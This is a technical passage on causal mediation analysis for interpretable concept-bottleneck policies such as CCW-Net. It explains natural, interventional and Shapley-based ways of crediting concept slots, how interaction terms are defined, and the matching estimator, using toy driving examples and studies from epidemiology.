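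In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained probes to read from the network's memory where the player and the boxes would move next. They then added the probes' learned directions to the memory, which changed the network's route.

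The Sokoban experiment measures the total effect of a chosen change in the representation while the level stays the same. This is not a natural effect, because the new memory values did not come from a second input. The experiment shows that changing the represented plan can change the player's route, but not how much of a level's usual influence on the route passes through that plan. In both studies, the rest of the network could still respond to the change and may have compensated for it, which would make the measured effects smaller than what the representations contribute in normal play.

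## Dividing the indirect effect among several concepts

An analyst has to divide the indirect effect among the slots to tell how much "climb" and "lead pursuit" each contribute to an action. Repeating the one-mediator analysis for each slot doesn't do this. Suppose a car's policy has a bottleneck with two slots, "obstacle" (m₁) and "downhill" (m₂), and its braking force is Y = 4m₁ + m₂ + 3m₁m₂. When a flat, clear road changes to a downhill road with an obstacle, both slots go from 0 to 1 and the braking force rises from 0 to 8.

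With the new input in place, moving "obstacle" back to 0 lowers the force by 7, and moving "downhill" back to 0 lowers it by 4. These effects add up to 11, not 8. Measured from the old input, the two effects are 4 and 1, which add up to only 5.

Slots in a trained network are also hard to separate. The encoder computes them all from the same features, so they tend to vary together, and some, such as "climb" and "dive", exclude each other.

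### Effects along paths

One way to divide the effect is to follow each path from input to action. Suppose another car computes its "danger" slot from its "obstacle" slot, with obstacle m₁ = x, danger m₂ = 2m₁ and braking force Y = 3m₁ + m₂. An obstacle raises the force from 0 to 5. The path x → m₁ → Y contributes 3 of this and the path x → m₁ → m₂ → Y contributes 2. These contributions are path-specific effects, which are natural effects restricted to particular paths.

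If K mediators have a known order, a path can pass through any combination of them, which gives 2^K possible paths (*Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators*, 2020). Each path's effect also has several versions, because each of the other paths can be held at its old or its new value. For two ordered mediators, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, 2014) count four paths with eight versions each, or 32 effects. Choosing one version per path gives 4,096 possible sums, of which 24 equal the total effect. They consider it feasible to estimate all 32 effects, but impractical to do the same for three mediators.

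Estimating path-specific effects also requires the correct causal order of the mediators. *Disentangling indirect effects through multiple mediators* (Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues, 2021) describes two errors that can occur in studies of people. If the second mediator actually affects the first, the estimate for the assumed path is generally biased. If a hidden common cause affects both mediators, an analyst can find an effect along a path that does not exist.

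Even a correct order may not be enough to divide the indirect effect, because of the *recanting witness* problem. To measure the 3 in the car example, the head must receive m₁ = 1 while m₂ takes the value it has when m₁ = 0. This requires m₁ to have two values at once, which is impossible for a patient. In a network, the analyst can do it with one extra line of code, by computing m₂ from a stored copy of the old m₁ and giving the new m₁ to the head. The computation graph also gives the order of the slots.

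In CCW-Net no slot feeds another, so every path from input to action crosses exactly one slot.

### Effects with random draws

Interventional effects need no order. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2016), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, define them by drawing each mediator at random from its distribution under one of the two treatments, given the case's baseline characteristics. Write M̃₁(1) for a random draw of the first mediator under the new treatment and M̃₁(0) for one under the old treatment. With two mediators, the indirect effects are:

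- IE₁ = E[Y(1, M̃₁(1), M̃₂(0))] − E[Y(1, M̃₁(0), M̃₂(0))]
- IE₂ = E[Y(1, M̃₁(1), M̃₂(1))] − E[Y(1, M̃₁(1), M̃₂(0))]

The two mediators are drawn independently, so the formulas require no assumption about how the first mediator's value under one treatment relates to the second's value under the other. The decomposition has a separate term for how the treatment changes the dependence between the mediators.

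The interventional effect through a mediator covers every route from the treatment to that mediator and then directly to the outcome, so it leaves out routes that continue through another mediator. For the car with the "danger" slot, the interventional effects are 3 for "obstacle" and 2 for "danger". A sequential analysis with natural effects gives 5 and 0, because it assigns everything that passes through the first mediator to that mediator. The interventional effects describe which slots the head responds to, while the sequential analysis describes where the signal entered the concept layer.

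The choice can matter with real data too. Vansteelandt and Daniel studied 29,580 women in England with breast cancer and asked why women in affluent areas were more likely to survive for one year. The total effect was 2.8 percentage points, and about half of it passed through the mediators. They divided that half in two ways:

| Path | Sequential analysis | Interventional effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
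| Age and stage of the cancer at diagnosis | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Surgical treatment | 0.3 points | 0.02 points |
| Dependence of treatment on age and stage | No separate term | 0.7 points |

The sequential analysis assumes that diagnosis and treatment have no unmeasured common cause, whereas the interventional analysis allows one. Among poorer women, those with advanced cancer were much less likely to have major surgery, and this link was weaker among affluent women. Using the interventional analysis, Vansteelandt and Daniel attribute a quarter of the survival difference to the difference in this link, which the sequential analysis doesn't separate out.

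Loh and colleagues show that when all effects are linear and no mediator changes the effect of another, each interventional effect is a product, as with a single mediator. It equals the treatment's overall effect on the mediator multiplied by the mediator's effect on the outcome with the other mediators held fixed. For "danger" this is 2 × 1 = 2. Psychologists usually combine this formula with the assumption that the mediators don't affect one another. Loh and colleagues conclude that the estimates remain unbiased without that assumption if they are interpreted as interventional effects.

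### When a policy needs random draws

Which kind of effect an analyst can measure in a network depends on the inputs at hand.

| What the analyst has | What to write into the slots | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An input and its counterpart, such as an edited image | The counterpart's own slot values | Natural, computed exactly |
| Many inputs with each label, but no pairs | Values from similar inputs with the other label | Interventional, estimated |
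| One input and a flipped label | Draws from a generative model | Interventional, estimated |

Pairs are easiest to obtain in a simulator, where one can restore a state and change a single thing. Recorded flights or drives usually have no counterpart, because nobody knows what the camera would have shown if, for example, the car had met a bend instead of a straight road.

The two kinds of effect can coincide. Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models*, point out that a random draw equals the case's own value whenever the baseline characteristics completely determine the mediator. A deterministic policy meets this condition if the analyst specifies the entire input. For such a policy, the draws vary only when the analyst specifies less, such as a label and a rough similarity to another input.

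In studies of people, Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, simulate the second mediator differently for each type of effect. For path-specific effects, their model of the second mediator includes the simulated value of the first. For an interventional effect, the model leaves out the first mediator, so the two draws are independent given the baseline characteristics. They recommend at least 1,000 draws per person. One of their implementations uses normalizing flows, as CCW-Net's training does. CCW-Net's flows leave out the values of the other slots, just as the interventional model leaves out the first mediator.

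### Three ways to credit one slot

Neither kind of effect settles what the other slots should be doing while one slot changes. Let v(C) be the action when the slots in a set C have their new values and all other slots have their old ones. For interventional effects, v(C) is an average over draws. There are three common rules for crediting slot j:

- **Moved alone:** v(j) − v(no slots). The other slots stay at their old values.
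- **Moved in a fixed sequence:** v(the slots before j, and j) − v(the slots before j). The slots earlier in the sequence already have their new values.
- **Averaged over all sequences:** the mean of the previous quantity over every possible order of the slots. This is the slot's Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley.

For the car with Y = 4m₁ + m₂ + 3m₁m₂, they give:

| Rule | "Obstacle" | "Downhill" | Sum |
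| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moved alone | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sequence: obstacle, downhill | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Sequence: downhill, obstacle | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Averaged over both sequences | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 |

The differences all come from the interaction term 3m₁m₂, which the rules assign to different slots or leave out.

*Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the names "reference-zero" for moving one pathway at a time from the baseline and "sequential" for switching pathways in a fixed order. In *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown*, Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2020) prefer to move each mediator alone, because the result then doesn't depend on how the mediators are numbered. With hundreds of genes as mediators, any numbering would be arbitrary. However, the separate effects may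 not add up to the whole indirect effect.

Vansteelandt and Daniel's own definition is sequential. IE₁ changes the first mediator's distribution while the second keeps its old one, and IE₂ then changes the second mediator's distribution while the first keeps its new one. An analyst can repeat the analysis with the mediators in a different order to see how much the result changes, as Loh and colleagues do in their 2019 paper. *Distributional Causal Mediation via Conditional Generative Modeling* (2026) recommends a scientifically meaningful order if there is one. Otherwise it suggests reporting the results for a few plausible orders, or their average, which depends on the orders chosen.

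The Shapley value includes every order, so it leaves no such choice. With K slots its formula is

φ_j = Σ_C [ |C|! (K − |C| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(C and j) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over all sets C of the other slots and |C| is the number of slots in C. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the slots in C come before j. With three slots, it is 1/3 when C is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one slot, and 1/3 when C contains both other slots.

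The analyst needs v(C) for all 2^K sets. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) analyses seven groups of events in a clinical trial, which gives 128 sets. A network with 112 concepts has about 5 × 10³³ sets, so for large networks the analyst must use a random sample of orders instead.

A Shapley value is also harder to interpret than the other two. Intervening on "obstacle" changes the braking by 4 or by 7, depending on whether the road slopes downhill, but never by its Shapley value of 5.5. Daniel and colleagues average their 24 decompositions in a similar way and say that they know of no intuitive interpretation of the result for two or more mediators. They suggest also reporting how much the averaged effects vary, which for "obstacle" means giving the range from 4 to 7 along with the 5.5.

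For a question about one intervention, such as what happens if the "obstacle" slot fails on a downhill road, the analyst should measure that intervention directly. The Shapley value is better suited to comparing slots when there is no reason to prefer one ordering of them over another.

Rountree and colleagues use two of these rules in the same paper. Their general formula for the effect of one slot changes only that slot and keeps the others at their old values. They cite Vansteelandt and Daniel for this formula, although that paper defines the effect sequentially. The results they report are averages over all orders. A slot's effect during training can therefore differ from its effect in the results, even for the same network and inputs.

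### How CCW-Net's estimator works

Rountree and colleagues calculate the effects from recorded test inputs, without using pairs. The method works for any policy whose action depends only on its concept slots.

The analysis compares two sets of test inputs whose labels differ only in one active concept, which is replaced by a mutually exclusive one. Set A contains all test inputs labelled "lead pursuit" and "climb", and set B contains all those labelled "lead pursuit" and "dive". Each set must contain at least 100 inputs. The aircraft's four label combinations allow four such comparisons.

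Grouping the slots ensures that every mixture of A and B has a label combination that occurs in the data, so no mixture describes an aircraft that climbs and dives at once. "Climb" and "dive" form one group, the swapped pair, and always come from the same input. "Lead pursuit" and "lag pursuit" are separate groups.

To find similar inputs, the program first rescales each input feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (For images, it uses the features in the backbone's last hidden layer.) The distance d between two inputs is the square root of their mean squared difference over all features. For each test input i, the program draws matches from A and from B among the inputs within a distance of 1.5. The chance of drawing an input is proportional to exp(−d²/2τ²), where the bandwidth τ is 0.25. Relative to an identical input, the weight is 0.61 at a distance of 0.25, 0.14 at 0.5,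 and 0.0003 at 1.

The program never matches an input i with itself, even when i belongs to the set it draws from, so the values for A and B both come from other inputs.

**Build hybrids and run the head.** The program draws 96 matches for each group and each set. It fills the slots with values from A, replaces one group at a time with values from B, and records how the action changes. In this invented example, the order is "lead pursuit", swapped pair, "lag pursuit":

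| "Lead pursuit" from | Swapped pair from | "Lag pursuit" from | Pitch command | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | A | 0.60 | |
| B | A | A | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| B | B | A | −0.40 | −0.95 |
| B | B | B | −0.42 | −0.02 |

The effect of a group is its mean change over all inputs, draws and orders. Three groups can be ordered in six ways, which together need only 2³ = 8 different hybrids per draw. CarRacing, where three concepts are mutually exclusive, has two groups and so two orders.

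The whole procedure in pseudocode is:

```
for each comparison (A, B):
    if A or B has fewer than 100 inputs: skip it
    groups = the swapped pair, and every other slot by itself
    effect[G] = 0 for every group G
    sample = up to 1,000 test inputs from A and up to 1,000 from B

    for each input i in sample:
        repeat 96 times:
            for each group G and each set S in (A, B):
                near = inputs in S, except i, with d <= 1.5
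                if near is empty:
                    match = the input in S closest to i
                else:
                    match = random draw from near,
                            weights exp(-d^2 / (2 * 0.25^2))
                value[G, S] = group G's slots in encoder(match)

            for each order of the groups:
                hybrid = value[G, A] for every group G
                for each group G in this order:
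                    before = head(hybrid)
                    replace group G in hybrid with value[G, B]
                    effect[G] += head(hybrid) - before

    divide every effect[G] by
        (inputs in sample * 96 * number of orders)
```

The program can store the slot values of all test inputs beforehand, so only the head has to run for each hybrid. The group effects add up to the difference between the average hybrid made entirely from B and the average made entirely from A. Real inputs can differ from these hybrids because the slots of a real input all come from one situation. Rountree and colleagues put that discrepancy into a separate residual. They calculate the percentages in their results from the sizes of the group effects.

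### Conditions for a causal reading

The estimates are causal effects only under several conditions, and CCW-Net's architecture guarantees some of them.

| Condition | Meaning for a policy | Guaranteed by the architecture? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Writing a slot's own value back into it leaves the action unchanged | Yes, if the analyst runs the same head |
| No confounding of slots and action | Given the input, nothing else influences both | Yes, if the head's randomness is separate |
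| No confounding of the comparison | Matched inputs from A and B differ only in the swapped concept | No |
| Positivity | Each slot could take a range of values for the given input | No, but only the flow used in training needs it |
| Overlap | Both sets contain inputs similar to each test input | No |

CCW-Net's design rules out confounding of the slots and the action, but the comparison between A and B can still be confounded. If the aircraft in the test data dives mostly at high speed, B contains faster aircraft than A, and a slot that encodes information about speed will seem to respond to the dive. Matching is meant to prevent this, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the matches.

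Perfect matches don't exist, because the labels depend on the input. A steeply diving aircraft and a climbing one must differ in at least the features that distinguish a dive from a climb. The distance averages over all the features, which can hide such a difference. If 16 features describe the state and one differs by 4 standard deviations while the rest are equal, the distance is √(16/16) = 1, well within the radius.

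When no input lies within the radius, the program uses the nearest one, however far away it is. A high rate of this fallback indicates that overlap has failed, but a low rate doesn't show that it holds. After the rescaling, the squared difference between two randomly chosen inputs averages 2 per feature, so their distance is typically about 1.41. A radius of 1.5 therefore admits inputs that are no more alike than random ones. The weights strongly favour closer inputs, but they only compare the candidates with each other. If the nearest candidates lie at distances of 1.2 and 1.4, the program draws the nearer one about 64 times as often, without using the fallback. Analysts should report the distances of the matches actually drawn, separately for A and B, and check whether the effects change with a smaller radius.

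Overlap fails completely when too few inputs have the required labels. Rountree and colleagues also tested CCW-Net on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as "has yellow belly". All photographs of a species have the same attribute labels, so a comparison would need species that differ only in one swapped pair of attributes. The test set has about nine photographs per species, far below the minimum of 100. Rountree and colleagues therefore set one attribute at a time to "absent" for each photograph and measured how much the output changed. This changes each slot alone, starting from the actual photograph, so the bird results divide credit by a different rule from the aircraft and CarRacing results.

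## Interaction between concepts and how its share is defined

The rules for crediting slots give different results when slots interact, so a reader of such results needs to know how large the interaction is and where the analyst put it. Published work uses the word "interaction" for three different quantities:

- Interaction between the input and a slot means that the effect of the input through a bypass depends on the slot's value.
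- The mutual-dependence effect arises because the treatment changes how the slots vary together.
- The non-additivity remainder arises because moving several slots at once changes the action by more or less than the sum of moving each alone.

### Interaction between the input and a slot

VanderWeele's four-part division of the total effect measures the interaction between the input and a slot. For the first toy car, the parts were 2, 0, 4 and 3. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* states what each part is due to and gives simple formulas for a mediator that is either 0 or 1. The formulas use the interaction contrast, I = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0), which is 4 for this car.

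| Part | What it is due to | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled direct effect, slot at 0 | Neither mediation nor interaction | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) |
| Reference interaction | Interaction only | I × M(0) |
| Mediated interaction | Mediation and interaction | I × (M(1) − M(0)) |
| Pure indirect effect | Mediation only | (Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)) × (M(1) − M(0)) |

The controlled direct effect and the reference interaction depend on the value at which the analyst holds the slot. Holding the toy car's slot at 1 instead of 0 makes the controlled direct effect 6 and the reference interaction −4, and leaves the other two parts unchanged. A negative reference interaction may therefore result only from the choice of reference value.

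Reference interaction can look like mediation. Suppose a car brakes with force Y = xm, where x is an obstacle signal that reaches the head through a bypass and m is a "wet road" slot. The slot is on in half of all cases, with or without an obstacle. An obstacle raises average braking by 0.5, but has no effect when the slot is held at 0. The total effect minus this controlled direct effect is therefore 0.5, even though the obstacle never changes the slot. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) uses an example of this form to explain why this difference is not a valid indirect effect.

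Both interaction parts are zero in a bottleneck, but only if the analyst counts all the slots as mediators. Suppose a policy has the equation Y = m₁ + m₂ + 2m₁m₂ and both slots copy x. An analyst who treats m₁ as the only mediator will find Y = m₁ + x + 2xm₁, with a mediated interaction of 2. This apparent interaction between the input and m₁ is actually an interaction between the two slots.

### Two terms for interaction between slots

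For a policy with a bottleneck and two slots, an analyst can choose slot values in two ways. One is to take both values from the same case. Let J(a) be the average action when that case is under treatment a. The other is to take each value from a separately drawn case. Let S(a₁, a₂) be the average action when the first slot's case is under treatment a₁ and the second slot's case is under treatment a₂. The indirect effect and its parts are:

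- Whole indirect effect: J(1) − J(0)
- First slot alone: S(1, 0) − S(0, 0)
- Second slot alone: S(0, 1) − S(0, 0)
- Non-additivity remainder: S(1, 1) − S(1, 0) − S(0, 1) + S(0, 0)
- Mutual-dependence effect: [J(1) − S(1, 1)] − [J(0) − S(0, 0)]

The last four add up to the first. Loh and colleagues (2020) define both interaction terms for any number of mediators and call the first of these the "remainder" effect. They hold the treatment at its old value throughout, which makes no difference in a bottleneck. Benkeser (2020), in *Nonparametric inference for interventional effects with multiple mediators*, calls the mutual-dependence effect the covariant mediator effect.

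A policy with a product term shows what the two terms measure. Let h = b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + b₁₂m₁m₂. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. Substituting this into the formulas gives:

- Non-additivity remainder = b₁₂ × (change in the average of m₁) × (change in the average of m₂)
- Mutual-dependence effect = b₁₂ × (change in the covariance of m₁ and m₂)

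The remainder and the dependence effect can be non-zero only if the policy contains a product term. The treatment must also change both mediators' averages for the remainder to be non-zero, and their covariance for the dependence effect to be non-zero. Loh and colleagues state that, for an outcome model of this kind with normally distributed mediators, the dependence effect is non-zero if and only if the treatment affects the covariance and the two mediators interact in their effect on the outcome.

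The condition changes with the form of the outcome model. If the logarithm of the average outcome is linear in the mediators, Loh and colleagues require no interaction term. The dependence effect is then non-zero if and only if the treatment affects the mediators' covariance and each mediator has its own effect. This is because e^(m₁ + m₂) equals e^m₁ × e^m₂, so adding mediators in the exponent multiplies their exponentials. The absence of a product term in a non-linear policy's equations therefore doesn't rule out a dependence effect.

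### Two slots that switch on together

Let h = m₁ + m₂ + 2m₁m₂, and suppose the treatment moves both slots from 0 to 1 in every case. The action rises from 0 to 4. Neither slot varies within a treatment, so their covariance is 0, which makes the dependence effect 0 as well. The interaction comes entirely from non-additivity, but how much of it appears in the results depends on the crediting rule.

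| Rule | First slot | Second slot | Left over | Interaction share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each moved alone from 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| First slot, then second | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Each moved back alone from 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 | −50% |

The interaction share here is the leftover divided by the total effect. Every row uses the same policy and inputs, so the share differs between rows only because the rule does. A share of 0% under a sequential or Shapley rule doesn't mean that the slots act independently, because these rules have already credited the interaction to the slots. The last row measures each slot by how far the action falls when only that slot returns to its old value. This credits the whole interaction to each slot, so the analyst has to subtract it once.

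Comparing two sequences recovers the hidden interaction. The first slot contributes 1 if it moves first and 3 if it moves second, and the difference of 2 is the non-additivity remainder. In *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models*, Loh and colleagues use sequential effects, so their decomposition has only one separate interaction term, the mutual-dependence effect.

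### Two slots that start to agree

Now let h = m₁m₂, where m₁ is a "slow vehicle ahead" slot and m₂ is a "short gap" slot. The car brakes with force 1 only when both are on. In light traffic, each slot is on half the time, independently of the other, so the car brakes a quarter of the time. In heavy traffic, each slot is still on half the time, but the two turn on and off together, so the car brakes half the time.

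The total effect of heavy traffic is 0.25. Each slot is on half of the time in both heavy and light traffic, so the effect of drawing either one from heavy instead of light traffic is 0, as is the remainder. The covariance rises from 0 to 0.25, so the dependence effect accounts for the entire total.

This does not mean that changes in single slots played no part. Suppose the analyst can simulate each situation in both kinds of traffic and finds four equally common cases:

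| Slots in light traffic (m₁, m₂) | Slots in heavy traffic | Change in braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

In these pairs, m₁ never changes, so every change in braking comes from m₂, which has a natural indirect effect of 0.25. If m₂ had stayed the same and m₁ had changed to match it, m₁ would have the natural indirect effect of 0.25 instead, but the proportions of slot values in light and heavy traffic would be the same. Interventional effects depend only on these proportions, so they are the same in both cases, and the 0.25 is included in the dependence term. With paired inputs, an analyst can often tell which slot changed.

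### An effect through a slot when no action changes

Miles raises a more serious objection to interventional effects. He proposes the sharp null criterion, which requires any measure of an indirect effect to be zero if, in every case, the change in the mediator caused by the treatment leaves the outcome unchanged. Natural indirect effects meet this criterion, but interventional ones may not.

A driving policy with the same equation, h = m₁m₂, can violate the criterion. In this example, the treatment is that the vehicle ahead brakes. The slot m₁ represents "brake lights" and m₂ represents "short gap". When the gap is short, the brake lights are below the camera's field of view, so m₁ stays at 0.

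| Half of the cases | m₁ before | m₁ after | m₂ | Braking before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long gap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short gap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The car never brakes, so the total effect is 0, and no change in either slot affects the action in any case. But the average of m₁ rises from 0 to 0.5, while the average of m₂ stays at 0.5. Drawing the two slots separately turns both on in a quarter of cases, so the interventional effect through m₁ is 0.25. The dependence effect is −0.25, which brings the sum back to 0.

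Miles's own counterexample has a single mediator and another variable that the treatment also affects. In some people the treatment changes the mediator, and in others the mediator changes the outcome, but nobody belongs to both groups. For a binary outcome coded 0 or 1, he can bring the interventional indirect effect arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4 by varying the probabilities.

### How much the objection matters for a policy

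VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated the problem in 2017. As Miles quotes them, an interventional effect without any natural indirect effect will occur "only in extremely unusual settings", because it requires the two groups to have no members in common. This reply may be weaker for policies than for patients, because a concept detector can easily fail in the situations where its concept matters, as in the example of the car with the hidden brake lights.

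Miles also proves that the interventional effect can have the wrong sign even when the groups overlap and at least one case has a real indirect effect. Suppose again that h = m₁m₂, and that m₂ is 0 in 49% of cases, −1 in another 49% and 1 in the remaining 2%. The treatment changes m₁ from 0 to 1 except where m₂ is −1. The action then rises by 1 in 2% of cases and never falls, so the true average effect is 0.02. But m₁ rises by 0.51 on average and m₂ averages −0.47, so the interventional effect through m₁ is about −0.24.

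A better reply is to compare only similar cases. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) discusses a counterexample of this kind and notes that the effect would be zero only if the analyst observed and conditioned on a hidden cause. That cause may be unmeasured in patients, but in a deterministic policy the input determines every slot, and the analyst has the input.

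In the brake-light example, matching on the length of the gap is enough. Among cases with a long gap, m₂ is always 0, so switching m₁ on has no effect. Among cases with a short gap, m₁ never changes. The effect through m₁ and the dependence effect are 0 in both groups.

Imperfect matching removes only part of the error. Suppose a fraction q of the matches have the right gap length and the rest have the wrong one. Both slots are on in a fraction q(1 − q) of the separately drawn runs, so the false effect is 0.25 if the matching is no better than chance (q = 0.5), 0.09 if 90% of the matches are right, and 0 if all are. CCW-Net's estimator has this problem because its distance measure can hide the one feature that matters.

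Matching also affects what the dependence term means. Loh and colleagues' 2020 definition uses the slots' overall distributions under each treatment. *Heterogeneous Interventional Indirect Effects with Multiple Mediators* (Rubinstein, Branson and Kennedy, 2022) defines the term among people with the same baseline characteristics and then averages it. For the brake-light car, the term is −0.25 under the overall definition and 0 under the one that conditions on the gap. Anyone who reports a dependence effect should therefore state which features they matched on.

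*General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (Liu, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes other path-specific effects, which are zero whenever no individual has an effect along the path and have the same sign as the corresponding natural effects. These are useful when researchers can't observe both versions of a case, but an analyst with paired inputs for a policy can measure the natural effects directly.

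Even without matching, the 0.25 has a valid interpretation as the average braking that would result if the "brake lights" slot came on in half of all cases regardless of the gap. Rubinstein and colleagues similarly note that an interventional effect can estimate how much changing one group's circumstances would reduce a social disparity, although its relation to individual mechanisms is unclear. In the car, 0.25 would be the predicted result of a fault that switched the slot on at random. It would be wrong to report it as the part of the car's current braking that passes through the slot, because none does.

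### Two kinds of interaction in CCW-Net

Rountree and colleagues' paper includes a residual term, IE_μ, for interactions among concepts, but the quantity measured as interaction differs between the training loss and the evaluation.

The independence loss in training measures non-additivity from zero. For each training input, Rountree and colleagues compute how far the action moves when all slots switch from zero to their actual values M. They subtract the movements that result from switching on each slot alone, and square the size of the difference:

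‖[h(M) − h(0)] − Σ_j [h(only slot j on) − h(0)]‖²

The residual in the evaluation is the difference between real matched inputs and hybrids. The group effects are Shapley values, so they already include all non-additivity. For two groups, the residual is therefore the mutual-dependence effect among the matched inputs.

The three examples distinguish the quantities. The loss in the table is averaged over inputs under the new treatment. The dependence effects assume no matching.

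| Example | Non-additivity remainder | Mutual-dependence effect | Independence loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two slots that switch on together | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Slow vehicle and short gap | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Brake lights and short gap | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The car with the brake lights has zero independence loss because its two slots are never on at the same time in the data. The product term affects the action only in the hybrids, which combine slots from different cases. A low independence loss therefore doesn't guarantee a small residual. If the loss were zero for every possible combination of slot values, h would be a sum of functions, one per slot, and both interaction terms would be zero for any treatment. But training computes the loss only on combinations that occur in the training data.

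When a comparison swaps "climb" and "dive", the residual does not include any dependence between them, because the estimator treats the two slots as one group. It includes only dependence between groups, such as between the "climb"/"dive" pair and "lead pursuit".

Rountree and colleagues calculate their percentages from the group effects alone, so the residual can be large without lowering the active concepts' share. Readers would need to see the residual, in the same units as the action, to judge how well the hybrids represent real inputs.

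### How shared attention weights make slots interact

Rountree and colleagues write that operations such as softmax, which turns the logits into attention weights, induce dependencies among concept activations. The softmax in CCW-Net's head makes the action a non-additive function of the slots, but it can't change how the slots vary together, because the encoder has already computed them. The treatment's effect on their covariance comes from the inputs and the encoder.

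The non-additivity arises because the weights always add up to 1, so when one slot gains weight, the others lose it. In the earlier head with two slots, which have values 2 and 4 and logits of 1, the weighted sum is 0 with both slots at zero, 1.46 with only the first on, 2.92 (0.73 × 4) with only the second on, and 3 with both on. The separate effects add up to 4.39, so the remainder is −1.39, or −46% of the joint effect. With logits of −1, each slot has a weight of only 0.27 when it is on alone, because the other slot's logit of zero gives it most of the weight. The separate effects then add up to 1.61, and the remainder is 1.39, or 46%. With logits of 0, the weights never change and there is no interaction at this stage.

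Adding slots that stay at zero weakens the competition. With two such slots added to this head, the remainder with logits of 1 would be −30% instead of −46%. The two inactive slots in the aircraft policy stay close to zero.

Rountree and colleagues give an exact formula for what zeroing slot j removes from the weighted sum. If c is the original sum, κ_j is the slot's own contribution and γ is the factor by which the other weights change, the difference is

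κ_j + (1 − γ)(c − κ_j).

The second part is the change in the other slots' contributions. It is zero if γ is 1, meaning the slot had a logit of 0 before the intervention, or if the other slots contributed nothing in total. Looking at this part for each slot can show whether a large interaction comes from the attention weights.

The tanh at the end of the head can add interaction even if the weighted sum has none. Suppose each of two slots adds 1 to the value before tanh. If that value starts at 0, each slot alone raises the command by 0.76, but both together raise it by only 0.96, because the command is close to its limit. The remainder is −0.56, or −58% of the joint effect. If the value starts at −2, each slot alone raises the command by 0.20, and both together again raise it by 0.96, so the remainder is +58%. The interaction is zero in both cases when measured before tanh.

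### Reading large, small and negative shares

An interaction share can be defined as the sum of the non-additivity remainder and the mutual-dependence effect, divided by the whole indirect effect. The share is undefined when the whole indirect effect is 0, as it is for the brake-light car, and unstable when that effect is close to 0. In both cases it is safer to report the terms in units of the action.

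The table gives the share for several policies when both slots go from 0 to 1 and the analyst moves each alone from 0.

| Policy | First slot alone | Second slot alone | Both | Interaction share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m₁ + m₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| m₁ + m₂ + 2m₁m₂ | 1 | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| m₁m₂ (both needed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| The larger of m₁ and m₂ (either enough) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −100% |

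When the share is large and positive, the analyst can infer little from the effects of single slots about what the policy does when the slots change together, and should report the effect of the combination. Treating the two slots in the third row as one group gives an effect of 1 with no interaction left, but that effect is no longer divided between the slots.

A negative share means that the separate effects add up to more than the joint effect. The slots may be redundant (as in the last row), compete for attention weight, or push the command towards a limit. A negative dependence effect can also arise because the treatment makes the slots less likely to be active together. If the dependence effect is about as large as a single slot's effect and has the opposite sign, as in the brake-light example, the analyst should check with paired inputs whether that slot changes any action.

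The size of a share also depends on the data. In the policy h = m₁ + m₂ + 2m₁m₂, suppose the treatment switches on only m₁, while m₂ is on in a fraction p of cases. The action rises by 1 + 2p on average, and the interaction contributes 2p of this, which is 17% if m₂ is on in 10% of cases and 64% if it is on in 90%. By the definition above, however, the interaction's share is 0%, because only one slot changes and its effect includes the 2p. The same slot can therefore have very different effects on two test sets under the same policy.

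A share may also be small because two large terms cancel out. Suppose h = m₁m₂ and both slots are always 0 before the treatment. Afterwards, exactly one slot is 1 in each case, and each is 1 half of the time. The remainder is 0.25 and the dependence effect is −0.25, so they sum to 0. Mutually exclusive concepts can easily produce this pattern, so it is better to report the two terms separately.

With limited data, a small estimate may be uncertain. In their paper on heterogeneous indirect effects, Loh and colleagues studied how self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their own abilities, affected fatigue among health care workers in China during the COVID-19 outbreak, with three groups of post-traumatic stress symptoms as mediators. The estimated dependence effect was 0.00, but its 95% interval ran from −0.27 to 0.16. The strongest effect through a single mediator was −0.33, through hyperarousal,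 a state of constant alertness. The data are therefore compatible with no dependence effect, but also with one almost as large as the effect through hyperarousal.

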